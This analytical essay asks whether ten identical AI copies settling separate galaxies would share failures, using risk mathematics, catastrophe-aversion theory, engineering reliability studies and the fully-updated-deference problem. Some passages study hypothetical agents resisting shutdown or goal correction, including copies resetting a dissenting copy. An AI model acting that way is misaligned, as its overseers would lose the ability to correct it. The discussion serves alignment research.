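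Once the engineers had the recordings, they could recognize the failure, because they knew that flight computers should keep running. The ten copies could recognize many design flaws in the same way. If Copy 2's mining software wrecks its machines, Copy 2 will have less energy than it expected, which gives it a reason to look for the cause.

The copies would get no such sign of a flaw in their values, because a copy that had filled its galaxy with minds in unchanging bliss would count this as success. Only someone with a different standard, such as one of the original builders, would see a failure. The engineering cases therefore support the claim that identical copies share their mistakes, but they give little reason to expect that a mistaken goal would ever be discovered as the Ariane error was.

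The copies might also behave differently despite sharing a flaw. In 2008 a cracked diode in a sensor sent a different signal to each of a space shuttle's four main computers during fuelling, and all four disagreed. The ten copies will observe different stars and act accordingly. One may build its blissful minds around small, long-lived stars and another around large, bright ones. An observer might take them for agents with different aims, but both would still have the flaw, however far apart they were.

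The harm from some value flaws, however, depends on local conditions. Suppose the builders defined happiness in a way that covers only minds like ours. If Copy 3's galaxy has inhabitants with very different minds, Copy 3 may take their planets apart for raw material without counting this as a loss. Copy 8 has the same goal but may never harm anyone, because its galaxy has no inhabitants.

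## When is shared failure worse than independent failure?

Suppose each of the ten galaxies has a 10 per cent chance of going badly. If ten unrelated civilizations settle them, the risks are independent. If ten copies of one agent settle them, and the only danger is a flaw in the original's goals, there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten go badly.

| | Ten independent civilizations | Ten identical copies |
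|---|---|---|
| Average number of good galaxies | 9 | 9 |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Chance that none fails | about 35% | 90% |
| Variance | 0.9 | 9 |

The averages match because each galaxy has a 90 per cent chance of going well in both cases, and ten times 0.9 is 9. Whether the failures come together makes no difference to that sum. It does make a difference to the variance, the average squared distance between the outcome and the mean. For *N* galaxies that each fail with probability *p*, where *r* is the correlation between any two of them, the variance is

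*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

With ten galaxies, each with a 10 per cent risk of failure, the variance in the number of failures is 0.9 when *r* is 0 (failures are independent) and 9 when *r* is 1 (all fail or none does).

Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, study the same pattern in deaths. They call one risk "more catastrophic" than another with the same expected number of deaths if it is worse on every scale that counts each further death as at least as bad as the one before. They prove that, if nobody's individual risk changes, the most catastrophic arrangement is the one with the most correlation. If ten agents each carry a 10 per cent risk, the most catastrophic arrangement is therefore to make them identical copies that may share a flaw in their goals.

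If the value of the future is the sum of the value in each galaxy, and each copy's chance of failure is fixed, shared failure is no worse in expectation than independent failure, even though it makes losing every galaxy more likely. There is a good argument for adding up value this way when it consists of people's happiness. Copy 7's failure doesn't make a life in Copy 3's galaxy any less happy, and each inhabitant has the same 90 per cent chance of a good galaxy under either plan. An agent with the goal "let there be more happiness" also adds up value this way, so it would not object to shared failure as such.

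### When extra good galaxies are worth less

Some kinds of value may not grow in proportion to the number of good galaxies. If what matters is that someone keeps human knowledge and art alive, the first good galaxy provides most of the value and the tenth adds little. *Space settlement and the time of perils* relies on a similar idea when it argues that only a minority of settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a large future.

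Suppose that value grows with the square root of the number of good galaxies, so that four are worth only twice as much as one. The ten copies have a 90 per cent chance of achieving a value of √10, or 3.16, so their expected value is about 2.85. Ten independent civilizations have an expected value of about 3.00. Independence is better by only about 5 per cent, because even a shared plan usually succeeds. The gap would be larger if a single good galaxy were as valuable as ten, because independent civilizations would be almost certain to achieve the full value, while the copies would still have a 10 per cent chance of achieving nothing.

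The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for giving extra weight to very large losses. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) describes his example of three environmental problems. One will certainly kill 200 people, another has an even chance of killing 400, and the last has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. The expected number of deaths is 200 in each case, but Sunstein would deal with the last problem first. He thinks losing about two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200 people.

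One reason to agree is that so many deaths would also destroy institutions that the survivors need. But this harm can be counted separately, without valuing any single death more highly. In the ten-galaxy example, there is no reason to use the square root unless the failure of the last good galaxy destroys something beyond the lives in it.

Value can also grow faster than the number of good galaxies. If a project needed all ten galaxies, the copies would have a 90 per cent chance of completing it, and the independent civilizations only 35 per cent. The economist Thomas Schelling considered a similar case, in which a family of four must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. Each person's chance of survival is the same however the family splits up, but Schelling thought they should all take the same plane, because then nobody is likely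 to be left in mourning.

### Aversion to the gamble itself

A person could accept that ten good galaxies are worth ten times as much as one and still dislike a 10 per cent chance of getting none. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory that permits this attitude. It starts from the worst outcome and gives each improvement a weight that depends on its probability. A cautious person might weight each improvement by the square of its probability, so that a 90 per cent chance counts as only 81 per cent.

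By that rule the ten copies are worth 8.1 galaxies, since there is a 90 per cent chance of getting all ten good galaxies together. With independent civilizations, the first few good galaxies are almost certain and count nearly in full, while the tenth has a 35 per cent chance and counts for only 0.12 of a galaxy. The total is about 8.5, so a cautious person should prefer independence even though the average is 9 in both cases.

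One reason for caution is that the ten galaxies are settled only once. A casino can ignore the spread of its winnings because good and bad nights average out, but a civilization that loses everything cannot try again. It seems reasonable for someone facing a single gamble to care about how badly it could end as well as about the average outcome.

The case against this aversion to shared failure is that it can give everyone in these galaxies a worse chance of a good life. Suppose each independent civilization had a 15 per cent chance of failure, while the copies still had a 10 per cent chance of all failing together. Someone who valued outcomes by the square root of the number of good galaxies would prefer the independent civilizations, with an expected value of 2.91 against 2.85. That choice would be hard to justify to any of the inhabitants. Such attitudes can also make the right decision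 about one galaxy depend on how the other nine have fared, even if nothing in the tenth can affect them.

Catastrophe aversion, a preference for less spread when the expected loss is the same, also conflicts with fairness. Bernard and colleagues start from the decision theorist Ralph Keeney's result that making people's independent risks more equal always makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic. If one of two people is certain to die and the other is certain to live, there will be exactly one death. If each instead has an independent 50 per cent chance of dying, the expected number is still one, but there is a 25 per cent chance that both die. Someone who cared only about reducing the spread would choose the certain death, and would also rather doom one named galaxy for sure than give each of ten an independent 10 per cent risk.

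Most people do not seem to be averse to catastrophe when researchers ask them directly. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of hypothetical choices about other people's lives. In 13 of them, people preferred the option with the greater spread of outcomes. In three they preferred the smaller spread, and three were mixed. This may be because people like the better chance that nobody dies. The copies have the same appeal, since they are much more likely to avoid losing any of the ten galaxies.

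These answers are weak evidence about what anyone should prefer. Most of the problems involved fewer than a thousand lives, and the wording can reverse which option most people choose. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain option, but when they were described as deaths, 78 per cent chose the gamble.

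### When a good galaxy can help a bad one

The President and Vice President of the United States do not travel together. Their case differs from that of Schelling's family because either can do the other's most important job. If each plane has probability *p* of crashing, travelling separately roughly doubles the chance of losing one but cuts the chance of losing both from *p* to *p*². That tradeoff is worthwhile if one survivor is enough to keep the government running.

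Good galaxies might be able to rescue or teach bad ones. If any one good galaxy could repair all the others, ten independent civilizations would almost certainly end up with ten good galaxies. The copies would still average nine, because when their shared goals are flawed, there is no good galaxy to repair the others. If help reached only half the bad galaxies, the independent civilizations would average 9.5. On average only one of the ten independent galaxies needs rescue, so rescue can raise their average by at most one.

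A civilization with bad goals might also conquer neighbouring galaxies or persuade their inhabitants to adopt its goals, and ten independent civilizations are much more likely than ten copies to include at least one like this. Whether contact between galaxies favours independence depends on whether good or bad civilizations are better at changing the others.

### Failures worse than emptiness

A failed galaxy might contain enormous suffering rather than being empty. Suppose that each failed galaxy is as bad as a good one is good. The average total falls from 9 to 8 under both plans, so correlation still makes no difference if value adds up across galaxies. But the chance that the ten galaxies together contain more bad than good is 10 per cent for the copies and only about 1 in 6,800 for the independent civilizations, because at least six of those would have to fail.

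If suffering is bad enough, this comparison reverses. Suppose one failed galaxy outweighs nine good ones. The total is then negative if any galaxy fails, and the chance of that is 10 per cent with copies and 65 per cent with independent civilizations. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid a universe that is bad on balance would now prefer the copies. But the average total would be below zero under both plans, so anyone who cared about the average would prefer to leave the galaxies empty.

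### Hazards that need only one failure

An any-one-fails hazard, such as vacuum collapse, destroys every settlement if a single settlement triggers it. If ten independent civilizations each have a 10 per cent chance of triggering one, the chance that all ten survive is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the risk of losing everything is about 65 per cent. If ten copies of one agent have the same 10 per cent chance but either all trigger the hazard or all refrain, the risk is only 10 per cent.

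*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a June 2025 forum post by JordanStone, argues against settling the galaxy mainly because a galaxy full of independent civilizations would give a disaster billions of chances to begin. The post lists ten possible hazards, including vacuum collapse, self-replicating machines that hunt down civilizations, and "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that converts ordinary matter on contact. Even if the chance of a disaster starting in any one star system is tiny, the post argues, the chance that somebody eventually triggers one is effectively 100 per cent.

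In a comment under the post, Toby Ord explained how this fits with the older idea that spreading out makes a civilization safer. He noted that when failures are independent, the number of backups needs to grow only logarithmically for there to be some chance of surviving forever. *Indefinite Survival through Backup Copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) had also explored this kind of protection.

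Suppose, for example, that each settlement has a 10 per cent chance of destruction every century, the survivors rebuild what was lost, and the civilization adds one settlement each time its age in centuries doubles. The risk of losing everything is 10 per cent in the first century, when there is one settlement, 1 per cent in each of the next two centuries, and 0.1 per cent in each of the four after that. Over all time, these risks add up to only 12.5 per cent.

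Backups give no such protection against a danger that reaches every settlement, and Ord credits the post with pointing out that more settlements can make that danger greater. He calculates that a civilization with 100 billion settled star systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. Reducing the risk to 1 per cent per century might not be very hard for one system, but for a civilization of 100 billion systems to be equally safe, each system would have to reduce its own risk to 0.00000000001 per cent per century.

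Ord combines the two effects in a simple model. Each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all the planets. With *n* planets, the risk of losing everything in a century is approximately

0.1ⁿ + *n*/1,000,000

With one planet, the risk is about 10 per cent per century, and with two it is about 1 per cent. The risk is lowest at about six planets, at roughly 7 in a million. After that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk is about 63 per cent. Ord calls the model overly simple and his numbers arbitrary, but it shows how there could be a safest number of settlements.

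*What to do in a vulnerable universe* (JordanStone, 2026) considers the idea of a best number of independent colonies, with enough to survive local disasters but few enough for people to coordinate or monitor. The number would depend on facts nobody yet knows, such as which hazards are real and how quickly the values of isolated colonies drift apart.

The same post treats the colonies' independence as part of the problem. JordanStone notes that if every star system were run by a computer with the same program, all of them would do roughly the same thing, so the probability of disaster would be very close to 0 or 1. The builders would not know which before departure, and might reasonably estimate the risk at 10 per cent. But adding more systems would not push that risk towards certainty, whereas it does when each system makes its own decisions.

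This advantage applies more to choices than to accidents. Ord suspects that the danger depends on the number of independently governed systems rather than the number of people, because a well-governed system can restrain its most reckless citizen. That favours the copies, because ten copies with the same sound goals would all refuse a dangerous experiment. But Ord also points out that accident risk multiplies even when every settlement is coordinated and has good goals. If each copy runs a machine with a separate 1 per cent chance of an accident that destroys everything, the ten together face a risk of nearly 10 per cent, the same as ten unrelated agents would.

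All this matters only if such hazards exist. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, doubts that they will doom the future. He replied under the 2025 post that an advanced civilization could probably watch for self-replicating weapons and destroy them before they became too strong. He also thinks that defence more likely than not has the advantage in space, because an attacker must concentrate a great deal of energy on a tiny, very distant target that can move unpredictably. He admits that this is only one argument and he is not very confident in it.

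Vacuum collapse worries Finnveden more, because no defence would work against it. The post gave a 50 per cent chance that it is possible, but Finnveden pointed out that this survey figure was for whether collapse is possible in principle. Respondents gave a lower probability that technology could cause it. The post's author replied that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden gave a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms as a counterexample. Physicists can predict how one would behave, but nobody could build it, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. This refutes the author's general claim about technology but leaves open whether anyone could cause a vacuum collapse.

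Even a hazard that travels at the speed of light might not reach all ten galaxies. Once cosmic expansion has carried them out of each other's reach, a disaster in one can no longer destroy the rest. Spreading out quickly is not enough. As another commenter explained, two probes that leave a common point in opposite directions at 70 per cent of the speed of light separate at only about 94 per cent of it, as measured from either probe, so a hazard moving at light speed could still catch them.

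### Copies that share only some of their risks

Real settlers would fall between perfect independence and perfect correlation. Reliability engineers often describe such cases with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, explains that the model splits a unit's failure rate into a part from its own causes and a part from causes it shares with the other units. Beta (β) is the shared part as a fraction of the total rate. In the model, a shared cause always brings down every unit.

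Suppose that a tenth of each galaxy's 10 per cent risk is shared. There is then a 1 per cent chance that one cause ruins all the galaxies, and otherwise each has about a 9 per cent chance of failing by itself. The chance of losing every galaxy changes as follows:

| Number of galaxies | Nothing shared (β = 0) | A tenth shared (β = 0.1) | Everything shared (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
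| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.00% | 10% |

Adding copies beyond the third galaxy barely reduces the risk of total loss. Getting that risk much below 1 per cent requires making the shared cause of failure less likely.

The variance is a poor indicator of the risk of total loss. When a tenth of the risk is shared, the correlation between any two galaxies is only about 0.09 and the variance rises from 0.9 to about 1.6, but total loss becomes 100 million times as likely.

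Bernard and colleagues caution that correlations between pairs do not determine how larger groups behave. Suppose three galaxies each have a 50 per cent chance of failing. In one universe, either none fails or exactly two do, and the four possible patterns are equally likely. In another, either all three fail or exactly one does, and the four patterns are again equally likely. In both universes, the failures of any two galaxies are uncorrelated, but the chance of losing all three is zero in the first and 25 per cent in the second. We therefore cannot work out how often ten copies will fail together just from how often two do.

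Engineers usually estimate beta from checklists. Rausand and Lundteigen describe one, from an international safety standard, that gives values of 0.5 to 5 per cent for the computers that control safety systems and 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and the devices that carry out the computers' commands. These figures would be far too low for a flaw in the ten copies' goals. Beta is practically 100 per cent for such a flaw and close to 0 for exploding stars in distant galaxies, so an overall beta for the copies would depend mostly on how likely a flaw in their goals is compared with local accidents.

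The model also leaves out hazards where any one copy's failure is enough to cause harm. These resemble cascading failures, in which one unit's breakdown causes the next. Making the copies different might lower beta, but if each copy could start a cascade, the differences would also create more chances for one to start.

### How safe must the single design be?

If value adds up across galaxies, one checked design does better than many independent ones whenever its probability of being flawed is lower than the average independent civilization's probability of failure. Suppose there are ten galaxies. Let *q* be the probability that the single design is flawed, and *p* the average failure probability of the independent civilizations. The copies then produce 10(1 − *q*) good galaxies on average, and the independent civilizations produce 10(1 − *p*).

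A shared design can do better on average than independent civilizations even if it is riskier than most of them. Suppose nine civilizations each have a 5 per cent chance of failing and a tenth has a 55 per cent chance. Their average is 10 per cent, so copies of a design with a 9 per cent chance of a flaw would produce slightly more good galaxies on average. If the independent civilizations also wasted a tenth of the value of every galaxy by racing, the break-even point would rise from 10 to 19 per cent.

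Other views about value set a different standard. The table gives the flaw probability below which one design would beat ten independent civilizations that each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, leaving aside the cost of racing:

| What matters | Break-even flaw probability |
|---|---|
| The average number of good galaxies | 10% |
| The same number, with cautious weights that square each probability | about 7.8% |
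| The square root of the number of good galaxies | about 5.3% |
| The average number, if good galaxies can rescue half the bad ones | about 5% |
| Having at least one good galaxy | 1 in 10 billion |
| Avoiding a hazard that any one failure would trigger | about 65% |

Moderate caution or diminishing returns lower the acceptable risk by about half at most, and careful checking might make up the difference. But someone who mainly wants at least one galaxy to go well would need the risk to be as low as 1 in 10 billion, which no plausible amount of checking would achieve. That person should prefer independent civilizations, provided that a failure in one cannot destroy the others.

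## Could the copies find and correct a flaw they all share?

The ten copies would want to fix a design flaw they all share, because it hinders their goals, but they would resist attempts to correct a flaw in the goals themselves.

### Repairing a design flaw

Suppose again that Copy 2 finds the unusual kind of star that makes the copies' mining software fail. Short of energy, it checks its records, finds the step where the software went wrong, and writes a fix. It then sends the other nine copies a warning, the fix, and its data on the star.

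Copy 5 can check Copy 2's claims itself, which matters because whatever damaged Copy 2's mines may also have damaged its judgement. Copy 5 can feed the star's data to its own mining software in a simulation. If the simulated machines break down too, the fault is real. Copy 5 can then test the repair in the same simulation, check that it doesn't change the goal, and try it at one remote star before installing it everywhere.

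Being identical helps the copies correct a shared flaw, because a diagnosis and repair that work for one copy work for all ten. Ten unrelated civilizations would each have to work out whether a fault in a neighbour's machines was relevant to their own.

The procedure depends on somebody surviving the first failure. If the flawed software runs an experiment that starts a vacuum collapse, Copy 2 cannot warn anyone. A failure that destroys only Copy 2 is less serious if Copy 2 has been sending out its records continuously, because the last of them will already be on their way. If it has sent only a regular "all well", the other copies will eventually notice that the messages have stopped, but they won't know why.

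A shared flaw can also stop the copies from looking for it. Suppose the copies treat any probability below one in a million as zero, and one of them considers reviewing the program that does this. It estimates the chance of a serious mistake in that program at one in two million, rounds this to zero, and cancels the review. The other nine copies make the same calculation and cancel theirs.

Even a clear warning may come too late. Suppose each copy meets the unusual star at random, on average once in 100 million years. The chance that a copy meets one within *d* million years is

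1 − e^(−*d*/100)

If the other nine are 2.5 million light years from Copy 2, roughly the distance from our galaxy to Andromeda, each has a 2.5 per cent chance of meeting such a star before the warning arrives, so probably none will. At 50 million light years the chance is 39 per cent, and three or four of the nine will have the same accident. At a billion light years practically all of them will. A fault that depends on running time, like the Patriot battery's clock error, is worse because it strikes all the copies that started together at about the same moment.

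### How long the copies can stay in touch

Gravity holds our galaxy and the other 54 members of the Local Group together, and copies in those galaxies could exchange messages for as long as the group lasts. Cosmic expansion carries everything else away. Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that after about 150 billion years, even light will be unable to cross from one group of galaxies to the next. Two earlier estimates were 100 billion and 175 billion years. Ord calls the time before the cut-off the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation.

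Contact with distant galaxies ends much sooner. However long it travels, a signal that leaves today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. This figure works like a budget. Each crossing between two galaxies uses up the distance that separates them today, even if expansion has since made the crossing much longer. If a copy travels out at nearly the speed of light, the journey uses part of the budget, and what remains limits how often the copy can send a message home and get a reply:

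| Distance from home today | Exchanges possible after arrival |
|---|---|
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | No limit from expansion |
| 50 million light years (the Virgo cluster) | About 160 |
| 1 billion light years | 7 |
| 5 billion light years | 1 |
| 9 billion light years | None, and no message ever gets home |

*AGI and Lock-in* considers an arrangement in which a central source interprets the goal and everyone else asks it about unfamiliar cases. But the first exchange with the Virgo cluster takes about 100 million years, and the last ones take billions. A copy 5 billion light years away can ask only one question, so distant copies would have to do most of their interpreting themselves.

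These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant. Recent surveys suggest that it may be weakening, though *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) notes that the strength of the evidence varies with the data and the analysis. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) fits one simple model to the measurements and finds a 93.8 per cent probability, given the model and its starting assumptions, that expansion will eventually reverse. However, expansion does not reverse in the best fit, and the result gives no date for a reversal. If expansion did reverse early enough, the galaxies might never lose contact, which would give the copies longer to warn one another about design flaws before the universe collapsed.

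### When every checker has the same wrong standard

More time to talk would do little to correct a flaw in the copies' values. Suppose the builders wrote the goal as "the happiness of beings whose brains are made of nerve cells". Suppose also that every copy runs its factories with billions of software minds, and that these minds have experiences, most of them miserable. In each galaxy, the factories support 100 units of happiness in beings with brains and cause 300 units of suffering in software. Better working conditions would end the suffering but slow the factories, reducing the happiness to 80 units.

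Leaving the factories as they are is worth 100 to the minds the copies count and −300 to the minds they don't, for a total of −200. Changing the factories is worth 80, so anyone who counts both kinds of mind will prefer to change them. The copies leave the factories as they are because they compare only 80 with 100.

Copy 3 may study its workers and correctly conclude that they suffer. This changes one of its beliefs but none of its aims. Suppose Copy 3 has also drifted a little and begun to care about the suffering, and it asks the other nine copies to amend the goal. Each of them uses the current goal to score the amendment's likely results, gets 80 against 100 for leaving the goal alone, and votes no. The nine-to-one vote establishes only that the nine still have their original goal, so it isn't strong evidence that Copy 3 is mistaken. They will treat Copy 3's new concern as damage and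 reset Copy 3.

Asking a higher authority doesn't help if it uses the same formula. The checkers in *AGI and Lock-in* either compare a system's goals with the original or check whether it intends to follow the central interpreter, and neither test shows whether the original was right. If the copies also used simple AI systems to screen out arguments that might unsettle them, those systems could easily screen out the case for software minds. Even the sensible step in Copy 5's repair procedure of checking that a repair leaves the goal unchanged rules out this correction.

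Whether the copies can correct the flaw depends largely on how the builders worded the goal. If the goal is "happiness, in whoever has it", and the copies merely believe that software cannot feel, the workers will be just as miserable, but the copies' mistake is factual. They would want to know about it, because by their own standard they are causing enormous suffering. They might still miss it, because no instrument detects experience directly and ten identical copies may all misread the indirect evidence in the same way. But new evidence could change their behaviour, whereas it couldn't if the goal itself excluded software.

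### Pressure from outside

States also have bad goals, and Bostrom lists several ways outsiders sometimes correct them. A rival may overtake a state that stagnates, or other countries may intervene. People may emigrate, foreign science and technology may filter in, and better societies elsewhere may inspire reform or revolution. He argues that none of these mechanisms would operate in a bad singleton.

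Physics would allow ideas, examples, intervention and emigration to pass between galaxies, at least during the era of connection. Ideas and examples travel fastest, because they can be sent as light, while intervention and emigration need ships, which are slower. News of cruelty in a galaxy 50 million light years away takes 50 million years to reach the reformers, and their fleet takes even longer to get there, so it arrives more than 100 million years after the events. But the ten copies have nobody different enough to correct them, because every neighbour is another copy unless there are aliens or human settlements that the agent doesn't control.

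Even with real outsiders, some of these pressures would do little to correct a flaw such as cruelty. Rivals overtake a state because it is poor or weak. A copy with cruel factories may be neither, and if cruelty makes the factories more productive, competition will favour that copy. Emigration puts pressure on a government by depriving it of workers and taxpayers, but a copy can manufacture new workers. The copy also controls the ships, and the nearest galaxies may belong to other copies that would treat the emigrants the same way. A few might escape to somewhere unsettled, which would help them but change nothing at home.

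An outside idea could reach a copy without correcting its flaw. The copy would welcome a better method of refining metal but disregard an essay on the suffering of software. Whether an example persuades also depends on shared standards. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions Bryan Caplan's argument that party members in the Soviet Union lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier, but those members already valued wealth and happiness. If a copy observed a galaxy where software minds lived well, it would judge the galaxy only by its output, such as 80 units where the copy could have produced 100.

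Intervention is the only pressure on the list that works without the copy's agreement, but the intervener would have to be stronger than the copy and have better values. The other copies would intervene only against a neighbour that had strayed from the goal, so their intervention would restore the flaw. Once the era of isolation begins, nobody outside a group of galaxies can intervene in it. Ord therefore lists setting each outpost off in a good direction as one of the tasks of the era of connection, when contact is still possible.

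### Building doubt into the goal

The builders could try to avoid this by giving the copies several candidate goals instead of one fixed goal, with a probability for each and a rule for learning which is right. This would help a good deal in the factory example. Suppose the copies assign a probability *p* to the view that software minds count, and measure all happiness and suffering on one scale. Better conditions would reduce happiness by 20 units and prevent an expected 300*p* units of suffering, so the copies would improve conditions whenever *p* is above about 6.7 per cent, even if they hadn't settled whether software minds count.

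Doubt might also make an agent accept correction from people who know more than it does. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an agent with three candidate goals, each equally likely to be right. The agent begins to pursue the first and sees its programmers move to switch it off. It infers that the first goal is wrong and that the other two are equally likely. Suppose a compromise between those two would achieve 40 per cent of what is possible under either, while the humans, who know which is right, would achieve 70 per cent without the agent. The agent then does better by letting them switch it off.

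The agent could instead avoid being switched off, study the humans until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. If it is more capable than they are, it might achieve 95 per cent. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist even while it is still uncertain. Once it has learned all it can, it averages over any remaining uncertainty and acts as though it had a fixed goal.

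This is harmless if the learning rule leads to the right goal, because an agent that knows what is good doesn't need correcting. Arbital agrees, and adds that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler to write than the values themselves. The builders may therefore make fewer mistakes in writing it. But if the rule is wrong, the agent will resist changes to it just as it would to a fixed goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that sincerely tries to satisfy human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, so it would accept correction only about the colour.

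In the factory example, the corresponding mistake is to leave software minds off the list of candidates, which sets *p* to zero. The usual rule for learning from evidence multiplies each candidate's probability by a factor that depends on how well that candidate predicted the evidence. Zero times any factor is zero, so no amount of evidence will raise *p*.

### Leaving the answer to later reflection

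A more ambitious plan is to let the copies discover values that nobody has thought of yet. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) proposes that an AI should aim to preserve the people and institutions that moral philosophy needs to keep developing. The AI would divide its belief among many value systems, update on new moral evidence, and protect a minimum level of welfare for all existing moral patients, the beings whose welfare matters morally. Copies built this way would have a reason to listen to Copy 3 when it spoke up for its workers.

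They would still need to decide who the moral patients are before protecting them. If the first list omits software minds, the minimum level of welfare doesn't apply to the workers, who may have no part in the institutions either. The workers' best hope is that someone inside the institutions argues for them, as has happened in human history, and that the rules allow that person to win.

The copies would also have to decide which kind of reflection should count. On one popular view of ethics, you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value, perhaps one who was better informed and had thought for longer. *On the limits of idealized values* argues that this view runs into circularity and indeterminacy. The ten copies would face both problems. Different ways of reflecting may give different answers, and to choose between them the copies would need a standard, which is part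 of what the reflection was supposed to provide.

Suppose the builders' rule is to gather a thousand wise minds, let them argue for a million years, and adopt whatever 90% of them accept. The builders admit only minds with nerve cells. The panel reasons carefully and concludes that software minds don't matter, because none of its members can imagine being one. Each of the ten copies convenes such a panel and gets much the same answer. All ten verdicts come from one rule for choosing panels, so they don't independently confirm each other. If Copy 3 suggests admitting software minds, the panel that excludes them will decide whether to do so.

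### Would the copies converge on the truth?

If there are moral truths, as moral realists believe, ten copies with a mistaken goal might reason their way to the right one, just as people who started with very different ideas about the stars ended up with the same astronomy. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that institutions with serious philosophical ambitions might converge on similar behaviour from a wide range of starting points. In that case, only institutions that refused to investigate some questions could keep arbitrary values.

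Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes how people can hit a very small target by aiming at it. Hardly any of the ways to shape metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because designers worked towards flight. But those designers could tell when a design had failed, because the aircraft crashed. A copy that mistreats its workers has no comparable sign of failure, because it sees only that its factories are meeting their targets.

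Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that moral reflection would bring everyone to the specific values that a near-best future needs. If moral realism is true, the correct view may be too alien to motivate people. If it is false, people with different starting points are unlikely to reach the same values. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of their essay, points out that even people who agree that only pleasure matters must decide exactly what sort of experience is best. It also warns that early decisions could restrict what later generations can choose. Sending out ten copies with a protected goal would be such a decision.

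The copies' starting evidence may also be biased. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped our moral beliefs for survival and reproduction, which gives us less reason to think they track the truth. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, treat these arguments as an obstacle to aligning AI with moral truth, and favour a "parliament" of moral views in response. Our sympathy for things with faces and voices plausibly comes from such selection. Copies that took their builders' intuitions as moral data could inherit this bias, and a parliament would correct it only if it included a view that gave weight to minds without faces.

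To correct the flaw, the copies would also have to act on the truth once they found it. Copy 3 could prove that the suffering of software minds is bad and still not act on the proof, because its goal mentions only happiness in brains. The builders could prevent this by making the goal "do what is right, whatever that turns out to be". A copy with that goal would act on moral discoveries just as it would on discoveries about mining, and its motive for preserving the goal would favour further inquiry. This is the best of the replies, but it works only if moral truths exist and the copies' methods can find them. If the methods are faulty, all ten copies will pursue the same wrong answer, believing it is right.

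The builders can still look for such faults before the copies leave, when people who don't share the agent's standards can inspect and change it. Ord calculates that each year of delay loses only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, and that a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent. If the chance of a shared flaw is 10 per cent, a million-year search would be worth the delay by reducing that chance to 9.98 per cent, provided no rival set out in the meantime.

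## Does building the copies differently make their failures independent?

Instead of searching a single design for flaws, the builders could have ten teams, with no contact between them, each write an agent with the same terminal goal. Each galaxy would get a different agent. If Copy 2's mining software failed near an unusual star, Copy 5's might still work there.

Engineers have tried this idea since the late 1970s and call it N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification of what it must do. All the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's output. If the failures are independent, this works as well as the majority votes that protect the copies' memory. With three versions that each fail on 1 input in 1,000, the majority is wrong on about 3 inputs in a million.

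Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) mentions several systems that already relied on dissimilar programs. The Airbus A310 used two to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two for signalling around Gothenburg. If the railway programs disagreed, the signals turned red. Some advocates thought that each version would need less testing, because the others would outvote its mistakes. They assumed that programs written separately would fail independently, and nobody had yet designed an experiment to test this.

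### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students to each write a program for a simulated missile defence. The program reads up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane and checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor. Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and all were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

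The 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. For each input, a program produced 241 true-or-false results, and it failed if any of them differed from a heavily tested reference program's results. Knight and Leveson estimate that a real system might take about 20 years to receive that many such inputs.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

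Some shared failures would happen by chance. If the failures are independent, the probability that more than one program fails on a given input is

*P* = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁

where *P*₀ is the probability that no program fails and *P*₁ the probability that exactly one does. Both follow from the programs' separate failure rates. Over a million inputs, this predicts about 127 shared failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post that reworks the figures. The real number was ten times as high. To test whether luck could explain the difference, Knight and Leveson divided it by the standard deviation expected under independence:

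*z* = (1,255 − 127) / √127 ≈ 100

If the failures were independent, *z* would exceed 2.33 only about once in a hundred experiments, so a value of 100 rules out independence for these programs.

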